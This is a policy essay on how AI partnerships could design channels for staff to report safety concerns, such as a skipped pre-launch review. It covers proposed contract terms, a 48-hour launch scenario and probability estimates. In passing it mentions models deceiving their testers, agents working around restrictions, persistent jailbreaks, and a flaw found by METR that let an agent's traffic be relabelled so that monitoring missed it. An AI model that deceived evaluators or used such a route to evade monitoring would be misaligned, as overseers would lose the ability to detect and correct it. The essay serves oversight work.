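Agreed standards make a report easier to settle. According to CIRAS's *Periodic insights 25/26*, the most common theme was rules and procedures, and one report described staff dispatching the same trains in several different ways. The company can compare what staff do with the rule book. Partners can likewise check a report of a missing safety review against their contract, if it requires one. A concern that a model has become too good at deceiving its testers is harder to settle, because companies disagree about how to measure this and how much is acceptable. A service like CIRAS could deliver that concern and bring back an answer, but the developer might answer only that it disagrees.

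Aviation can learn from small, frequent incidents before people die. AI development has some incidents like this. Engineers at several companies may see agents work around a restriction or find that the same jailbreak still succeeds, and a body that collects their reports, as NASA does for aviation, could spot the pattern. Major model releases are much rarer, so there may never be enough reports of skipped reviews to show a pattern.

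Unions advise CIRAS, sit on the aviation committees and could enforce the Accord. Few people who build AI models or label their data have a union, and it is hard to see who else would pursue a case that both partner companies would prefer to drop. Staff at each company could elect representatives, but unlike most union officials, those representatives would depend on the companies for their jobs.

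The FAA can offer immunity because it can impose penalties, and the NRC could make demands of Millstone because the plant needed its approval to restart. The European Commission can enforce the EU's AI Act, but no US agency licenses AI models the way the NRC licenses reactors. Partners would have to create similar pressure by contract. For example, a distributor could refuse to offer a new model until the developer had answered every serious concern about it in writing.

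The Accord worked by contract too, but it relied on rich customers putting pressure on suppliers who needed their orders. A developer could use the same method to make its labelling agencies protect their staff. The method is less likely to work on the developer, because an agency or a small toymaker can't threaten to take away the developer's business. A large cloud distributor might be able to. Several distributors that jointly refused to sell a model would have more influence, but they could face problems under competition law.

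## Comparing channel designs for an AI partnership

The cloud engineer who cannot find a partner's safety review would take the concern to their own employer under separate channels, to the developer under mutual-access channels, to a joint committee under a shared board, to a body outside both companies under independent intake, or to a public authority under a regulator channel.

No AI partnership has published results that allow a direct comparison, so the table labels the kind of support for each assessment. "Direct" means that at least one case, policy, agreement or law concerning AI companies supports it, and often only one does. "Analogy" means the evidence comes from another industry or an experiment, and "judgment" means the assessment rests on reasoning alone.

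| | Separate channels | Mutual-access channels | Shared board | Independent intake | Regulator channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access for partners' staff | None at the other company (direct) | Good (direct) | Usually through a manager (judgment) | Good (analogy) | Depends on the law (direct) |
| Protection of identity | Fair until the report changes companies (judgment) | Fair (judgment) | Poor (judgment) | Good, except in very small groups (analogy) | Good (analogy) |
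| Independence | Poor (direct) | Poor (judgment) | Fair (judgment) | Good if neither partner controls its funding (judgment) | Good (analogy) |
| Technical competence | Good only on the company's own part (judgment) | Good (direct) | Good (direct) | Good only with inside access (direct) | Limited so far (direct) |
| Speed | Slow (judgment) | Report arrives fast, answer may not (direct) | Fast if it can meet at short notice (judgment) | Slow (analogy) | Slow (direct) |
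| Power to stop a release | Only the company's own (direct) | Strong if the developer's leaders agree (judgment) | Strong on paper, easy to bypass (direct) | None unless a contract grants it (analogy) | Some in the EU, little in the US (direct) |
| If both companies' leaders agree to ignore a concern | It stops (judgment) | It stops (judgment) | It stops (judgment) | A record survives outside (analogy) | It can continue (analogy) |

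Mutual-access channels and a shared board bring a concern to people who understand the model and could stop its launch, but who usually want it to go ahead. An independent intake or a regulator gains less from the launch, but tends to know less about the model and work more slowly.

An outside body can learn a lot if a developer gives it internal access. Charnock and colleagues report that METR, during its pilot at Anthropic, found a flaw that let a change to a single setting relabel an AI agent's traffic so that the monitoring missed it. METR thought some of its findings would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. But even invited outsiders can lack access they need. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they could not query the model involved.

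Embedded evaluators might also become an informal channel for concerns that staff haven't raised with management. Charnock and colleagues count this possibility as a drawback for the developer, but it could bring attention to a concern that would otherwise go unaddressed, provided the evaluator knew in advance what to do with it.

Funding is a problem for an intake that serves only one partnership. Anthropic expects its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. CIRAS can risk annoying one of its roughly 2,000 members, but an intake with two members could not risk losing either. A single intake serving many partnerships would be safer.

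The regulator channel is growing. *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available* (Laguerre, 2026) reported that New York's attorney general was encouraging AI workers to report unsafe conduct confidentially. In June 2026, two US senators proposed amending the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass, to include protections very similar to those in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* called this route the proposal's best chance of a vote.

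*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) proposes a dedicated government office. The office would take anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, pay rewards, employ enough staff to sort the tips, and advise people who are unsure whether they have grounds to report. This would address the lack of technical knowledge at a general prosecutor's office, but investigations would still be too slow to finish before most launches.

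### 48 hours before launch

Suppose the engineer notices the missing review at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the developer plans to launch the model at 9 a.m. on Thursday.

With separate channels, the engineer reports to the cloud company's compliance team. If that team aimed to acknowledge reports within two business days, as OpenAI does for misconduct reports, its acknowledgement might arrive just as the model went on sale. A faster team would still have to find the right person at the developer. The cloud company's one quick option is to keep the model off its own platform, which it can do without the developer's agreement if the contract permits. The engineer's managers would have to accept the lost sales, and the developer could still launch the model on its own website.

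With mutual access, the engineer writes to the developer on Tuesday morning. Someone there can probably find out within an hour whether the review took place. If it did, a two-line reply settles the matter. If it didn't, the compliance team has to persuade whoever controls the launch date to delay it, and if the team fails, the launch goes ahead. The engineer may also hear nothing, as Shane Jones did when he reported a suspected flaw to OpenAI. In that case, the engineer can't tell which of these has happened.

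Members of a shared board would know whether they had reviewed the model, so they wouldn't need to investigate. But in this scenario the launch team has already bypassed the board, as Microsoft did in India. The board's objection would be much more effective if the release software required its sign-off before a model could go live. The engineer would also need a way to contact the board without going through a manager.

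An independent intake that worked like CIRAS would tell the engineer to find someone who could act immediately. A faster intake would need a person on call and a phone number at each company that someone answers at night. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which proposes safeguards for a government-led AI project, recommends emergency channels for imminent threats. It also recommends having a surrogate represent dissenters so that they can stay anonymous. On Tuesday afternoon, a surrogate could ask the developer for the review record without naming the engineer. If only three people could have noticed the gap, the developer might still guess who reported it, unless the intake also made such requests at random for other releases.

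A regulator would almost certainly be too late to stop the launch, since the EU's AI Office aims only to acknowledge a report within seven working days. It might also have nothing to enforce, because skipping a promised review does not always break a law. The engineer could still file a report on Tuesday to create a dated record and perhaps gain legal protection. The regulator could then act after the launch, when the developer can still withdraw the model.

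The scenario is harder if the leaders of both companies know about the missing review and have agreed to launch anyway. Separate channels, mutual access and a shared board all lead back to those leaders. The independent intake can object, and the regulator can investigate later, but neither can stop the launch by Thursday. Stopping it would require a hold that the leaders had committed to before this launch was at stake. Charnock and colleagues note that US meat inspection relies on something similar. A plant cannot slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, so stopping production doesn't require persuading anyone.

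It makes sense for the engineer to write to the developer and the independent intake on the same morning. The developer can resolve an innocent mistake quickly, and the intake can press for an answer if the developer doesn't reply.

### What a second route adds

The benefit of a second route depends on whether both routes can fail for the same reason. The percentages here are invented, but they show how this works. As before, six steps that each work 90% of the time let 53% of concerns through. Crossing a company boundary adds two more steps, because the engineer's employer has to forward the report and the developer has to accept it as its own to deal with. If each of those works 70% of the time, the chance drops to 26%:

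0.9⁶ × 0.7² ≈ 0.26

Adding an independent intake that succeeds 40% of the time would raise the chance that at least one route works from 26% to about 56%, assuming its failures are unrelated to those of the first route. The first route fails in 74% of cases and the second in 60%, so both fail in about 44% (0.74 × 0.60).

That gain shrinks if one confidentiality agreement covers both routes. Suppose fear of the agreement keeps people completely silent in half of all cases. The chance that either route works then falls by half, from 56% to 28%. The first route alone would have a 13% chance, so the second adds only 15 points. If the partners exempted reports to the intake from the agreement, it would weaken only the first route, and the combined chance would be about 48%. In this example, the exemption adds about 20 points, more than the 15 gained by adding the second route without it.

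Both routes also fail if the engineer never notices the gap, if both intakes forward the question to the same launch manager, or if using either route puts the same contract at risk. A more independent second route would start with someone else, such as an evaluator who can see the review records. Software that blocks any release without a completed review would be more independent still, because it doesn't depend on anyone speaking up.

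### Terms for a partnership contract

Each company can enforce a contract against the other, unlike many public commitments on AI safety. Koch and two co-authors recount that President Trump called the commitments in the White House accord that OpenAI signed "morally binding".

Nobody has tested the following terms in an AI partnership, so "direct evidence" means that an AI case shows the problem the term would address, not that the term is known to work. The time limits are suggestions.

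| Term | What the partners would agree | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of partners' staff | Anyone who works on the system under a contract or subcontract may use either company's channel | Analogy |
| Named owner for each hazard | One person answers for each listed hazard, including skipped reviews | Analogy |
| Deadlines | The clock starts at the first report to either company; a decision must come before launch | Analogy for the clock, judgment only for its length |
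| Duties to forward and to answer | A company that cannot fix the problem forwards the report within one working day; the other replies with its decision and reasons | Direct evidence |
| Temporary hold | Either company's safety lead or the independent intake may pause a release for up to 72 hours over a missing check | Analogy |
| Escalation to both boards | An unresolved concern goes to directors of both companies on the same day | Direct evidence |
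| Carve-out from confidentiality | Good-faith reports to a partner, its evaluators, the intake or an authority do not breach the agreement | Direct evidence, though disputed |
| No retaliation through the contract | Neither company may end, shrink or refuse to renew a contract because of a report | Analogy |
| Survival | The duties last as long as either company sells, hosts or uses the model | Judgment only |
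| Drills and published statistics | The partners send test reports through the channel and publish the results | Judgment only |

#### Who is covered

The whistleblower group AIWI proposes in its *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) that US law protect everyone who has access to a system under a written agreement. That wording would cover the cloud engineer, data labellers and embedded evaluators. In a contract it might be too broad, because every customer who accepts a developer's online terms arguably has such an agreement. The partners could limit the full set of rights to people who work on the system and give customers an ordinary reporting address.

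The fraud data are the main support for opening the channel to outsiders, but they provide little evidence of how well a contractor can judge a model's safety.

The partners should also protect people whose job is to report problems. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) warns that employers may otherwise argue that such people were "merely doing their job" and deny them protection. An embedded evaluator could easily be denied protection for this reason, and so could a staff member who liaises with one, the role Tomek Korbak had at OpenAI.

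#### Owners, answers and deadlines

Adding more recipients can blur accountability, as the bystander experiment and the Jones case both suggest. A named owner reduces this risk.

Where the owner should work is less clear. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives one argument for spreading such work among the teams that build the systems. A central team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them, and its members are not the people closest to the models. But an owner who reports to the launch manager has a conflict of interest. The best arrangement is probably for the engineering team to investigate a hazard and for someone outside the launch team to decide whether the answer is good enough.

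A channel needs a duty to answer concerns as much as a duty to forward them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* calls for a dissent channel that resolves concerns instead of just recording them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that collecting information about incidents does not by itself reduce risk. A useful answer would tell the engineer whether the review took place, what the developer decided and who made the decision.

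Reports may also need to reach parties other than the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends sharing outside risk assessments with every party that may need to act on them, and suggests that the same system could carry information about adverse events. In a partnership, the company that confirms that a review was skipped could have to tell every distributor of that model, not only the one whose engineer found the problem.

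#### False alarms and delay

A developer might reasonably fear that nervous or hostile partners would use the hold to repeatedly block launches. The partners can resolve most false alarms quickly by limiting the hold to questions of fact, such as whether the model passed the agreed review. Such questions take little time to answer if the records are in order.

Suppose staff question ten of a year's 100 releases. In eight cases, the developer finds the completed review within two hours. In the other two, no review was done, and each hold lasts the full 72 hours. The total delay is at most 160 hours, of which false alarms account for at most 16. A developer with disorganised records would lose more time, but that is partly a reason to improve the records.

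Under this limit, a researcher who thinks a fully reviewed model is too dangerous has no missing document to point to, and would be in much the same position as the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch. Giving every such person the power to stop a release would be impractical. A reasonable compromise is to let the release go ahead only after the hazard's owner has replied in writing to any serious objection, and the directors of both companies have received the objection and the reply.

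Competing partners might also misuse a hold to delay a rival's product. The contract could allow only one hold per missing check, require the company requesting the hold to give its evidence, and let the independent intake end a hold that has no factual basis. Updates that fix an urgent security flaw should be exempt and reviewed afterwards, because delaying them could leave users exposed to the flaw.

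Like the SEC, an independent intake open to the public would also have to handle people who file large numbers of reports, and software could send far more than any person. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) describes a new hotline that encourages AI agents to report one another. Such reports might reveal problems that no person had seen, but an intake should keep them in a separate queue so that they don't bury an urgent message from an engineer.

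#### Secrets and identities

Every additional recipient could leak information. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but an intake system holding warnings about several developers' unreleased models would be a much more attractive target.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that fear of exposing trade secrets can also make companies report less. It recommends that standard incident reports avoid free text and use categories broad enough to contain many reports each. This protects both secrets and people but removes details that someone might need to fix the problem. The partners could keep the full account with one investigator at each company and send only the categories to any wider database. The paper also cites the EU's rules on aviation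 incidents, which combine a duty to report with non-punitive treatment and the removal of identifying details.

In the 48-hour scenario, the intake needs very little confidential material. It could ask the developer about a named release and a named check without holding the model or any test results. When it needs more, Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators work on company-managed devices and restricting copies taken off the premises. They also warn that sharing a document can expose it to a later legal demand, so the contract should require the recipient to tell the document's owner if a court asks for it, where the law allows.

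Redactions are easier to judge when the outside body can describe them. After Anthropic's redactions to its assessment, METR could still publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An intake with the same right could say publicly that it had confirmed that a review was missing, without revealing which capability the review covered.

The confidentiality carve-out should name who may receive a report. OpenAI's disputed dismissals of three researchers show how much can depend on whether a company has authorised a conversation with an evaluator, though it is unclear whether a carve-out would have saved their jobs.

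#### Retaliation through the contract

A developer could retaliate without punishing the cloud engineer personally, by giving the next contract to another cloud company whose staff ask fewer questions. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* found that between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in its sample suffered retaliation. People whose cases are known well enough to study may have suffered more than most, and the figure does not separate out lost contracts. The best evidence on lost contracts comes from British rail contractors, who said that reporting injuries made it harder to win work.

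Motive is hard to prove, so the contract could shift the burden of proof. If a company ended or reduced the contract within a year of receiving a report from its partner's staff, it would have to show an arbitrator that it had a different reason. A failing agency would gain little by filing a trivial report to protect its contract, because the developer could still drop the agency by showing a record of poor work from before the report.

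Retaliation could also come after the partnership ends, and hazards can appear then too. A distributor may keep hosting a model after it stops working with the developer, and an evaluator may realise only after its six-week visit that something it saw was important. The survival term covers both situations. It rests on judgment alone, since none of the documented AI cases involves a concern that arose after a partnership ended.

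#### Escalation when the leaders agree

Escalation helps only if the directors can act. Charnock and colleagues stress that an oversight body needs independence and the authority to compel action. The nonprofit that oversees OpenAI kept control over safety and security decisions after a corporate restructuring, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), so a concern that reached its directors would reach people with formal power over the release. The chief executive did not mention the India test to the directors, which is direct evidence for sending concerns to them in writing.

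A contract does little to protect the review if the developer and the cloud company both want to skip it, because neither will sue the other and they can amend the terms whenever they like. The Bangladesh Accord avoided this problem by letting unions take a brand to arbitration. An AI partnership could give its independent intake the same kind of right, and require both boards to vote on any change to the safety terms and notify the intake beforehand. This would be one of the more important additions to the contract, and probably one of the hardest to get the partners to accept.

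#### Drills

Drills can supply data much faster than real concerns about one model. In the calculation above, the two boundary steps together worked 49% of the time. If that were true of a real partnership, five test reports would all get through both steps only about 3% of the time (0.49⁵). Five successful drills would be decent evidence that the steps work more than 49% of the time, as long as staff could not tell that the reports were tests. The drills would not show whether the companies would stop a profitable launch.

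The published statistics could include the number of reports, the share that came from partners' staff, how long each report took to reach someone who could stop a release, and the number that led to a change. They should also count near misses, such as skipped reviews that someone caught before launch. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes near misses and published records of how specific incidents were handled among its criteria for assessing AI incident reporting. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may push to leave a near miss out of a summary because it caused no harm, even if it exposed an important weakness.

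### The case for one responsible company

The developer usually knows the model best, and a single decision-maker can act quickly and is clearly responsible for the result. If a shared board approves a release that goes wrong, each partner can point to the other's vote. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how nuclear liability law often makes the plant's operator liable, while limiting the amount and requiring insurance. Some researchers see this as a precedent for catastrophic AI accidents.

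This is a strong argument against giving several companies a permanent veto, but a much weaker one against giving their staff a way to report concerns. Each US nuclear plant has a single licensed operator, but contractors' workers can still take a concern to the operator or the regulator. An AI developer could likewise keep the final decision on its release while being required to respond to a concern from a partner's engineer, accept a short hold if a review is missing, and tell both boards about a serious objection.

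Making one company responsible for the decision could discourage reporting if the company thought every report it recorded would later count against it in court. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should separate incident reporting from liability, as aviation does, and set up independent investigators. The partners could agree not to use a report as evidence against the company that forwarded it. That company would still be liable for the skipped review, and the agreement could not bind a regulator or an injured customer.

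The company responsible for a deployment will sometimes be the developer's partner. Microsoft controlled the Bing test in India, so leaving the decision to one company would have left it to Microsoft, which went ahead without the board's review. A partnership would have to decide before each deployment which company is responsible, and the other company's staff would need to know whom to call there.
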